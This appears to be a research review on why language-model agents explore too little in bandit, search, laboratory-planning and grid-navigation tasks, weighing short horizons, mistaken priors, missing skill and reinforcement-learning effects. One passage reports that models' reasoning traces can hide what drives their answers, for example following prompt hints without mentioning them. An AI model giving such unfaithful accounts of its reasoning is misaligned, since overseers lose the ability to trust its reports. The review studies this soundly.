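Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning limit the number of steps in each attempt, because long attempts are expensive and often add nothing. On two benchmarks, *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that agents earned about the same reward across a twofold range of limits, while the cost kept growing. It proposes setting the limit from the length of the agent's own successful attempts, which saves money, but a model trained this way may rarely encounter a task where a long search eventually succeeds. Too tight a limit does more harm. When *LexiHorizon* (2026) halved the amount of text a search agent could use per attempt, the share of valid answers fell from nearly 100% to 67%, and the training signal for sustaining long searches weakened.

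*When Greedy Wins* trained models on bandit episodes of 50 rounds. Models rewarded for copying UCB often beat it on average by giving up on disappointing options sooner, which can be a good policy over 50 rounds. But they also did well on average in runs six times as long, so it's not clear that they had learned a belief about episode length.

A model can also act as if its horizon were short without believing that it is. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) points out that long outputs become exponentially unlikely if there is always some chance of stopping. With a 1% chance of stopping after each word, fewer than 1% of texts would run past 500 words. For an agent that takes it into account when planning, a constant chance of stopping is mathematically the same as discounting the future.

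*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes penalties that developers, including some developers of frontier models, use in training to keep attempts short. One gives a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeds its budget, even if the attempt succeeds. Another subtracts a small amount from the reward for every step, starting with the first. A model trained under the second rule may continue to act as if each step counted against it, even when its users would happily pay for more steps.

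Asking questions also burdens users. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) presents a method that lets an agent ask only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds that burden. A model that had learned to avoid bothering people would make a similar trade-off, but nobody would have specified how much weight to give the burden.

Models' priors come from text in which names usually mean something and rewards usually have a familiar scale. Austin and colleagues tested the first expectation with misleading labels, and the second by comparing average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 with −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options are the same in both sets, so the best policy is too, but models explored much more when the payoffs were negative. An agent that expects positive rewards would do this, because a loss of 25 would suggest that something better must exist. A general lack of effort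 or skill would not predict this difference, so it is some of the best evidence for a mistaken prior.

Other habits are harder to justify with a prior. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options each paid off a quarter of the time. Models almost always began with the one listed first. At the most predictable settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses. Starting at the top of a list is sensible if lists tend to put the best item first. But a rational agent would keep choosing that option after repeated losses only if it believed the other paid off even less than a quarter of the time. Strong priors don't explain behavior in every domain either, since Akke and colleagues found that models' beliefs over-reacted to new data in biochemical tasks.

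### Changing the horizon

The Horizon Task, a psychology test described in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), changes only the number of choices a player has left. The player chooses between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices to control what the player knows, then gives the player either one free choice or six, and compares the first free choice in the two cases. *CogBench* (2024) adapted the task for language models.

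*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that models explored more than people at the start of a four-armed bandit task and less towards the end. An agent that kept track of its horizon would do that if the payoffs were fixed. But the payoffs changed over time, so old information became outdated and continued exploration was worth more. The models may have had a reasonable sense of the horizon but a mistaken prior that the payoffs were stable.

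Studies that ask models directly about future rewards have had mixed results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or some other amount after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The paper concludes that larger models give the future considerable weight. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't respond consistently to a larger reward or a shorter wait. A model's choices about money over five years may also reveal little about how it values its next twenty searches.

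A better approach is to estimate discounting from behaviour in the task itself. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's preferences together with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 and a probability ω that the model looks only one step ahead. An experimenter who left out δ and ω could mistake a short-sighted agent for one with different goals. The joint estimates predicted new choices better than estimates that assumed perfect planning. The experiments used resource-sharing games, but the same method could distinguish short-sightedness from weak pursuit of a goal in a bandit problem.

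### Telling agents their budget

If agents stop early because they lack information about their remaining budget, providing it should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that search the web, in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. On a set of difficult questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly with a limit of ten searches and 12.6% with a limit of a hundred, though it used only 14 on average at the higher limit. It often stopped because it had concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. They then added a running display of the budget used and remaining, and accuracy rose to 12.8% at a limit of ten and 14.6% at a hundred. All three models improved on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

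These gains are real but small, and part of them may come from the advice that accompanied the display on how to search at different budget levels. An agent that knows its budget can also still plan badly, because it may misjudge how much of that budget the task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five frontier agents to predict a range for the budget they still needed as they worked. How well agents did on the tasks correlated only weakly with how well they made these predictions (about 0.35).

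Some agents make the opposite mistake and search too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents recognised a failing tool's results as useless at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching until their eight actions ran out. The basic prompt left out the limit and the fact that a missing answer counted as wrong, so carrying on could have been reasonable. When the prompt included both, small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) tended to answer on the last possible action. With twice as many actions, these models waited until the sixteenth and did no better.

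Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. A rational agent with mistaken beliefs would still act on them. The probabilities a model states may not be the ones that drive its choices, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that the model is rational and merely misinformed.

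A single mistaken horizon also can't explain an agent that explores too much in one task and too little in another. In one task in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model had to pay to inspect candidates before choosing one. It found the best option, worth 93.29 points, early on, but went on to inspect all 14 candidates at a total cost of 134 and finished with −40.71. After further training, the model stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and finished with 66.29. In another task, the model without this training spent most of its budget before checking what else was on offer, and then couldn't afford the item it wanted.

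Resource-rational analysis offers a broader defence of such agents. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), it values a computation by weighing how much it should improve the decision against the resources it uses. A choice that looks poor may then be the best use of limited thought. *R³-Bench* (2026) tested something close to this by giving six leading models several problems to solve on a shared budget. In one condition, with moderate pressure and no tools, three of the six would have done better by dividing the budget equally than they did with their own allocation. For those three, the effort of thinking is a weak excuse, because equal division takes almost no thought.

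### *Failing to Explore*

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this reading, because its set-up removes most of the reasons that could justify exploring too little. The prompt gave the total number of queries, and each reply included the number left, so the model had no reason to assume a short horizon. (GPT-4's prompts in 2024 also included the number of rounds.) Each of the three tasks contains a trap that is easy to find and hard to leave.

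In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The main version has seven hills no higher than 5 and one narrow peak of height 20. In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching network of 772 nodes with hidden values, and can query only nodes next to those it has already seen. Three entrances lead to long paths whose values rise early and then almost stop rising. Three others start lower but climb by 4 at every step, up to 45. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 on-off switches to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that depends on four of the switches, and getting only some of the four right earns no credit.

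The comparison programs are each a few lines long. The one for HillSearch spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. The one for MaxSatSearch tries random settings for half its budget, then flips one switch at a time. The one for TreeSearch picks its next node at random but favours nodes that follow high values. The scores below are for 48 queries, as a fraction of the best possible result.

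| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Every model scored below the simple program on every task. GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, so its scores are not the best it could do, but more reasoning didn't help GPT-5 mini. The people who wrote the programs knew where the traps were, which gave the programs an advantage. Still, the programs beat every model over a wide range of settings, so the result doesn't depend on careful tuning.

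Larger budgets often helped little. In TreeSearch, raising the budget from 36 to 60 queries moved Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.71 to 0.72 and GPT-5 mini from 0.67 to 0.73. GPT-5 was an exception, rising from 0.58 to 0.77.

### What could still excuse the models

Only the best result counted, so a bad query lost no points and leaving queries unused gained nothing. In the earlier example, this would be like lowering the loss for trying B from 0.1 to zero. The only drawback of a distant query was that the model couldn't use it to refine a result it already had. Training might still have left a model with a tendency to avoid long tasks, but that would be a reason to stop querying, and the models mostly kept querying, but in the wrong places.

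The remaining explanation is a mistaken prior. Qwen2.5-7B typically spread its first six HillSearch queries over the range and made the other 42 near hills it had already found. Six queries would be enough if all hills were wide, and nothing in the prompt ruled that out. But finding the top of a wide hill takes only a few more queries, and after that even an agent that believed all hills were wide would gain nothing by staying near it. The prompt also included a warning that the curve might have many local peaks. The high peak rises above all the others over a stretch of about 0.24, so 48 evenly spaced queries, about 0.21 apart, would certainly find it.

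In TreeSearch, a model could reasonably expect a path that starts well to continue well. That justifies entering a trap, but not following it for another 30 or so nodes after the values have almost stopped rising. The prompt also included the rule that neighbouring values never differ by more than 4, so a path that goes 1, 5, 9 is rising as fast as possible. A model can find such a path in 12 queries by looking two nodes into each of the six entrances, and can reach its end in ten more.

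Under-exploration is slightly easier to justify in MaxSatSearch. Changing one switch at a time is sensible if the conditions are roughly independent, and it would be odd to expect a single condition repeated 80 times. But the prompt included the total number of conditions and the fact that they carried weights, so a model stuck at 40 out of 120 had good evidence that it was missing something large.

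The best remaining defence is that JafariRaviz and colleagues chose problems on which climbing from a good start fails. That strategy works on many ordinary problems, so a model that favours it might do well on average. A prior favouring it can explain why models enter the traps, but it would explain why they stay only if it were so strong that dozens of disappointing results barely changed it.

### Why separate runs help

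JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the 48 queries into two, three or four independent runs and kept the best result. Splitting usually helped, even though the best possible single run would do at least as well, since it could make all the same queries in sequence. Four runs of 12 queries raised GPT-5's score in TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94. But Qwen3-4B, already at 0.91 in TreeSearch, gained nothing there, and GPT-5 did slightly worse in MaxSatSearch with three or four runs.

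Splitting helps when extra queries add little to a run that has started badly. Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 20% of the time. At least one of four short runs then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that if the chance of success follows a power law that grows more slowly than the budget, splitting helps whenever the budget is below some threshold.

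On TreeSearch, GPT-5 and several other models scored close to what a player would get by picking an entrance at random and going straight down. Half the entrances are good, and a good path is 12 nodes long, so by a rough calculation this player would score about 0.7 in one run of 48 queries and 0.95 as the best of four runs of 12. Runs of nine queries are too short to reach the end of a good path, and GPT-5 scored only 0.65 with four of them.

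Starting over helps because the model no longer sees its earlier steps. This suggests that its history was hurting its performance, whereas a rational agent would have used that history to correct its prior. It doesn't prove that the model was irrational, since an agent with a wrong prior can also benefit from being forced to start again.

Summaries had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-7B, the only model given them. Every few queries, a summary of the results so far replaced the full history. Dividing the run into six such stretches, for example, raised the model's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries contained no new data, but they listed the largest unexplored gaps and included a question about whether the "previous agent" had got stuck on a local peak. The summaries could have corrected a mistaken prior, compensated for a missing skill, or simply kept the model from anchoring on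 its earlier choices.

### What a change of instructions can do

A mistaken horizon or prior is still a good explanation for under-exploration when the prompt omits information or misleads, as with unstated search budgets, suggestive labels and unfamiliar reward scales. It is a poor explanation for the results in *Failing to Explore*, because the models knew the budget, could explore without risking points and had plenty of evidence against their first guess.

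Where this explanation holds, weak exploration is not a stable limit on what a model can do, because a user could get much more exploration from the same model, without any training, by stating a longer horizon or saying that searches are free. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that when the number of steps was left open, some models ended long exploration tasks too early and others too late, so it added a version with a fixed number of steps. An evaluator who used only the open version would partly be measuring how long each model assumed the task should last.

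In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever gave up on the failing search tool by default. When one line in the prompt added a small price per search, it answered almost every question, but the usefulness of its results did not affect when it stopped searching. Instructions can therefore change how much an agent explores much faster than they improve its judgment about when to explore.

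## Under-exploration read as a lack of skill

If a model explores too little because it doesn't know where to look, a tool or summary that shows it where to look should help more than encouragement or a stated budget. The most detailed evidence comes from Akke and colleagues, who had five recent models plan simulated laboratory campaigns and tracked the models' apparent beliefs.

### Choosing experiments

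The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of a campaign's ten rounds, the model read the results so far and picked three to ten new experiments from a fixed set. The outcomes came from a lookup table of known results. The seven datasets covered proteins, self-assembling peptides, two chemical reactions, molecules for organic solar cells and metal catalysts. Each candidate was a combination of parts. One reaction, for example, had 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. That made 1,728 combinations, of which the model could test 50. The budget never covered more than a tenth of the candidates. The prompt gave the current round and the number of experiments left, so the model had no reason to assume a short horizon.

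Akke and colleagues wrote three versions of each prompt to vary how much prior knowledge a model could use. The default version gave the real names and properties of all the ingredients. The "alias" version kept the properties but mostly replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The "blind" version hid the chemistry entirely, so the model combined cars, animals and trees to maximise an unknown function.

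Akke and colleagues compared the language models with statistical optimisers. These fit a model to the results so far, which gives every untested candidate a predicted value and an uncertainty, and then use a rule such as UCB to pick the next batch. On each dataset, random picks score 0 and the best optimiser scores 1. The language models beat the best optimiser on two datasets, the peptides and the solar-cell molecules, but no set-up clearly beat the average optimiser across all seven. Including real names and properties in the prompt was worth about one extra batch of experiments compared with the blind prompt, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches.

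Chemical knowledge sometimes led to worse choices. In one reaction, the best ligand is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known ligand for that type of reaction is X-Phos. GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh in 48.5% of its picks when the prompt hid the ligands' names, but in only 5.6% when it showed them. X-Phos rose from 12.3% to 63.3%. GPT-5.4 often wrote that CgMe-PPh might be worth exploring, then left it out. This looks more like a mistaken prior than a missing skill. But the models also explored poorly among cars and trees, which a prior about ligands can't explain.

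### How the models' beliefs moved

If a model had a stubborn prior, its beliefs would hardly change in response to results. To check, Akke and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, read each reasoning trace (the text a model writes before it answers) and estimate how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination. They also inferred these beliefs from the picks alone, and the two sets of estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

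Their two diagnostics rest on the same idea, that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If it expected to be more confident in a ligand after the next batch, it should already be more confident now. The Martingale score tests this directly. It is the slope β₁ in

b(t+1) − b(t) = β₀ + β₁ b(t) + error

where b(t) is the probability the agent gives an ingredient in round t. A rational agent has a slope of zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall back and low ones to recover, so earlier updates went too far. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to climb further whatever the results, which is entrenchment.

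The other diagnostic, excess movement, compares how far beliefs travel with how much uncertainty they remove:

Z = Σ‖π(t) − π(t−1)‖² − (u(start) − u(end))

Here π(t) is the full list of probabilities in round t, and u = 1 − Σπ² measures how spread out they are. Akke and colleagues report Z per round. Suppose there are two ingredients and the agent moves from 50/50 to 80/20. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and u falls from 0.5 to 0.32, also by 0.18, so Z is zero. If the agent then swings to 20/80, it adds 0.72 of movement but leaves u unchanged. A rational agent can do this once through bad luck, but over many runs its movement equals its reduction in uncertainty on average. An agent that over-reacts has a positive Z.

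Noise in the estimates makes a rational agent look as if it over-reacts, because a belief that the judge overestimates in one round will usually appear to fall in the next. Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for this, assuming that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. When they tested the correction on a simulated rational agent with noise added, the slope went from −0.035 to 0.002.

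Even with the correction, the models over-reacted on all six datasets where the method could measure beliefs, and with all three prompts. The first batch of results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later batches did. So the models weren't ignoring evidence. This undermines the best remaining argument that they were acting rationally, which is that their priors were so strong that disappointing results barely changed them. But the measurement averages over many ingredients, so a few beliefs could still have barely changed. In a fifth of its campaigns with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh.

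Over-reaction also seems to conflict with an earlier result by Gupta, Hartford and Liu, who found that open-weight models did no worse when the outcomes in their history were shuffled at random. Akke and colleagues suggest that both results occur because the models choose new candidates close to those already in the prompt. Shuffling changes which candidate has which score, but the same candidates remain listed. That would explain why performance stayed the same, but some of the apparent response to data may then be a response to which candidates the prompt lists.

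### Intending to explore and staying close

To find out what the models were looking for, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula to their picks:

P(x) ∝ exp(V·μ(x) + U·σ(x))

where μ(x) is a candidate's predicted value, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and both come from one statistical model that is the same for every player. V shows how strongly a player favours high predictions, and U how strongly it favours uncertain ones. For the language models with reasoning switched on, U was around −3. A candidate whose uncertainty was one standard deviation higher was therefore only about a twentieth as likely to be picked, given the same predicted value. None of the optimisers that predict values avoided uncertainty this much, not even the greedy one.

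The models also picked combinations similar to ones already in the prompt. Only one comparison method stayed closer to its history, and it only changes one part of the best candidate at random. Akke and colleagues call this tendency "context-stickiness". Reasoning before answering didn't reduce it, and made it slightly worse on the distance measure.

Yet 92% of the reasoning traces mentioned exploration, and in 94% of the cases where a model proposed trying something uncertain, its batch included at least one of the ingredients it had named. But the models' picks were no further from the history, and their ingredients no rarer, when their traces expressed the strongest intention to explore. Both findings can hold because a model can do what it said it would by adding one untested solvent to its best recipe, which is only a small change.

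Akke and colleagues then gave the models a tool that ran the statistical optimiser and ranked candidates by a rule the model chose. The tool closed roughly half the gap in U between the language models and the optimisers that seek out uncertainty, and the models' stated intentions began to predict their actual exploration. But their picks were no more novel than those of a greedy optimiser, and their scores did not reliably improve.

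Akke and colleagues saw a larger change when they removed the list of past results from the prompt and left only the tool. U rose to about the level of Thompson sampling, and intentions predicted exploration even better. Because they had also removed the tool's option to include or exclude particular ingredients, they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the list accounted for most of the effect.

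This is good evidence that the list of past results limits the models' exploration. It also fits the finding of JafariRaviz and colleagues that models often do better when they start again with no memory of earlier queries. It's weaker evidence that the models can explore well without the list, because an agent that sees no data can rely on little except the tool's ranking, so some of the exploration comes from the tool. Novelty also recovered only partly. With the blind prompt, the picks of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been 0.20 to 0.32 less novel than random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the history and the filter gained back only 0.03 to 0.06. It was unclear whether the change helped or hurt performance. Staying close to past results may even help on datasets where good candidates resemble each other.

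Akke and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt that told the models to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty. The added sentence raised U slightly with the blind prompt and left the models' distance from the history about the same. A model that only needed a reminder should have responded more. Akke and colleagues point out that they tried only one such sentence, which isn't enough to show that no instruction would work.

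### Finding the way on a hidden map

Laboratory campaigns require statistical judgment, but in a simpler kind of exploration the agent only has to remember where it has been and go somewhere else. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models on grid maps. The agent sees only its own cell and the directions it can move in. The map has four to eight task locations with meaningless names, and the agent can complete some tasks only after completing others. When it finds a location, it learns which tasks come before and after that one, but not where they are. It wins by completing the final task within a move limit of three times the number of open cells.

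It's hard to say which move is best on a map that the agent can't see, so Park and colleagues count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would produce it. If the agent knows of no task that it could complete now, it has to explore, and its targets are the unvisited cells next to those it has visited. If it knows where the final task is and has met the requirements, it has to go there. When it could either complete a known task or look for new ones, both are acceptable. A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any of its current targets.

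That rule alone would let an agent wander back and forth forever between two targets, since each step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also keep a "stale score" that covers the steps since the agent last made progress. It goes up when the agent closes a loop, or enters the same cell or uses the same passage for a third time. Going back once is not penalized, because a careful explorer of an unknown map never needs to walk any passage more than twice. An error counts as an exploration error if the agent had to explore at the time, as an exploitation error if it had to complete a known task, and as both if either was acceptable.

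Across models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. Part of this correlation follows from the experiment's design, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. The correlation shows that exploration was the bottleneck on these maps, but it may not be on others.

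Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time. They behaved alike for the first half of a run, and then Gemini explored more. In one example, Claude had two equally short routes and took the one through cells it had already seen, when the other would have shown it new ones. This may not have been a fault, since an agent that already knows all it needs has no use for new information. But if it was a fault, the metric wouldn't have detected it.

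Park and colleagues also improved the harness for two weaker models. After every move, a short program added a summary of the cells visited, the reachable cells not yet visited, and the tasks ready to complete.

| Model and harness | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
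| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, basic | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

The model could have worked out everything in the summary from earlier messages. Such a large gain from bookkeeping alone is what we'd expect if the model lacked skill, whereas a model that didn't care about the goal should have gained much less. But the basic prompt asked for only a one-line move, which left little room for notes, so GPT-4.1 may have been held back more by having nowhere to write than by an inability to keep track. It also made fewer exploration errors and succeeded more often when the prompt included an extra sentence telling it to prioritise unvisited cells. A similar sentence had little effect in Akke and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because "go where you haven't been" is much easier to carry out than "reduce uncertainty" over thousands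 of chemical combinations.

On a separate set of maps, Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with meaningful names, the steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, though it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. These figures are rough because there were only 20 runs per condition.

### Acting on a blurred map

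An agent can also go wrong because it has misread its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model could see the whole grid, so the study tested navigation rather than exploration, but it shows how misreading the surroundings can look like a lack of purpose.

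The researchers recorded the model's activations just before it reasoned about a move. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether each grid cell held a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. The probe was right for about 70% of cells. It placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids (15 by 15), but often missed walls. The model seemed to represent the grid imprecisely while keeping roughly the information it needed for the task.

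They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. An evaluator who divided performance by capability would treat such moves as evidence of weak effort, unless a separate test had already measured how well the model reads maps.

That percentage probably overstates how many mistakes came from wrong beliefs. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so if the decoded map puts the goal slightly out of place, some wrong moves will look correct on it by chance. The percentage was indeed highest on fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, which suggests that the model had information the probe didn't decode.

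There's also little evidence that the decoded map controls what the model does. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, so whatever guides the choice is spread through the network.

Before settling on fully visible grids, the same researchers had tried hiding most of the grid until the agent came close. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, revisited places it had already been and headed for dead ends it had already seen, and a higher reasoning setting didn't help. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. Both models reasoned about the next step from their current position and almost never about where they had been. Park and colleagues' summary supplies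 that history. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved hidden maps without it, but the two tests differ too much to show how much models had improved between them.

### Proposing candidates and using data

The skill is also uneven between suggesting options worth trying and picking the best option from existing data. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested these two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*

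On the simplest test of using data, a model read the payoffs of five buttons and had to name the one with the best average. GPT-4 did worse as the record grew longer, but GPT-5 mini was always right. The models did worse when each button's payoff also depended on changing numbers on a screen. Linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, beat them all on that test. It also beat the models, including GPT-5.2, when the situations and actions were described in words and payoffs no longer followed a straight line, though it was right only about 70% of the time.

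The models were better at proposing options. In one task, a model picked ten films from a list of 1,682, and UCB then ran for 1,000 rounds to identify which of the ten a particular viewer liked. Harris and Slivkins repeated this for 943 viewers. Lists from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, earned 735 points on average and those from Qwen-2.5 earned 672, while ten random films earned 570. In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested five titles, which were scored on their similarity to the real one. Its titles were much closer than those a search program chose from other papers, though a title written for the abstract has an obvious advantage over one written for a different paper.

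In these tasks the models made their suggestions before seeing any results. They were using what they already knew to narrow down a huge space, which no standard bandit algorithm can do, but they weren't exploring in the full sense of acting to learn something. The film lists may simply have contained films that most people like. Asking the models to ignore popularity hardly changed the scores, but the models may have been unable to follow that instruction.

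The same knowledge can mislead a model when the best option is obscure, as it misled GPT-5.4 with X-Phos. Harris and Slivkins' results suggest having a language model propose the candidates and a conventional algorithm decide how often to try each one. A model that needs this help lacks part of the skill of exploring, even if it can propose candidates and the algorithm can't.

### Unable or not bothering

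Akke and colleagues' claim that the models wanted to explore and couldn't depends heavily on the models' reasoning traces, which are an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and may keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. In some of Akke and colleagues' runs, the models chose a batch of experiments without writing any reasoning first, so it isn't clear that they needed the reasoning when they did write it.

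The prompts also encouraged the model to mention exploration by describing the task as active learning, asking it to "maximize discovery potential" and requiring it to explain its strategy. A model that had learned how scientists write would mention exploration in most of its answers, whatever it was going to pick, so the 92% figure alone is weak evidence about intentions. GPT-5 mini's ratings of how much exploratory intent a trace showed agreed well with those of two other models, but correlated only weakly (0.24) with the number of exploratory ideas in the trace.

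The effect of the tool is better evidence. If the model's talk of exploration had been empty, it should have stayed unrelated to the picks when the model received uncertainty estimates, but the two became correlated. However, a tool also saves effort. A model that didn't put in the effort to search thousands of combinations for an informative one might still select a rule that does the searching. Once it had written that it would use such a rule, its picks would match its stated intention almost automatically.

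More reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. It didn't reduce stickiness in Akke and colleagues' experiment, which they take as a sign that the models weren't just making too little effort. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found something similar with reports of bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest effort setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt made a larger difference. So more effort can fail to help a model that is able to do a task but hasn't understood what the task calls for. In Akke and colleagues' experiment, neither reasoning nor the added sentence did much, which makes a lack of skill more likely, but a better instruction might have worked.

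"Inability" may also be too strong a word. GPT-5.4 could surely work out how much a candidate differs from the fifty in its prompt if someone asked it to. It seems to lack the habit of making that comparison unprompted, or the judgment that it matters. Karim and Keon's models re-tested old candidates less once they had a list of untried ones, which the models could probably have written themselves. For a user's purposes this is still a lack of skill, because the model explores badly on its own. But it's a less serious problem than an inability to understand uncertainty, and a better harness can make up for much of it.

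Skill could be tested more directly, without relying on the traces. *DistressBench* (2026), which assesses replies to people in crisis, did this when models left out something a good reply should contain. It showed each model a reply with the missing element beside one without it. In one condition the model chose the better message, and in the other it read the criterion and said which reply met it. For 85% of what the models had missed, weighted by importance, they could identify the right reply when given the criterion but didn't otherwise prefer it. For another 4%, they couldn't tell the replies apart. The method has its own biases, since models tend to prefer their own replies.

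An experimenter could test whether a model lacks the skill to explore by showing it two unlabeled batches of experiments, its own and a more informative one. If the model can't say which batch would teach it more, it lacks the skill, but if it can and still submits the less informative batch when the goal and the budget call for learning more, the problem is something else.

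## Whether training removes the deficit

If models explore badly because they lack a skill or have learned a bad habit, developers may be able to fix the problem through training. Their main method for training agents is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned high rewards more likely. This can make the model explore more or less, depending on which attempts earn high rewards.

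### What the reward reinforces

In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where R is its own reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

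Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to find a mug and put it on a table within a step limit. It earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and in four of the attempts it looks round the house first. If the mug is always on the kitchen counter, looking round mostly uses up steps, so perhaps only one of those four attempts succeeds, against three of the other four. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The attempts that began with looking round average −0.5 and the others +0.5, so the agent learns to look round less. If the mug were somewhere new each time, the success counts might be reversed, and the agent would learn to look round more under the same rule.

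*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads according to how strongly it correlates with success. In a simulation with a very simple policy, a trait that was not part of the reward became more common when it accompanied good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones. When no attempt displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change. An agent that always heads straight for the counter therefore never makes an attempt in which looking around could lead to a higher reward. The less a model explores at the start, the harder it is to teach it to explore through rewards.

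### The knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of training on bandit problems with 5, 10 or 20 arms that lasted 50 rounds. They used Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small and now old.

Before any extra training, the models stopped exploring early. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones 65%. They tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the arms. The smallest model also tended to choose whichever arm appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low. The largest model mostly avoided this, but it still favoured the best arm it had already tried.

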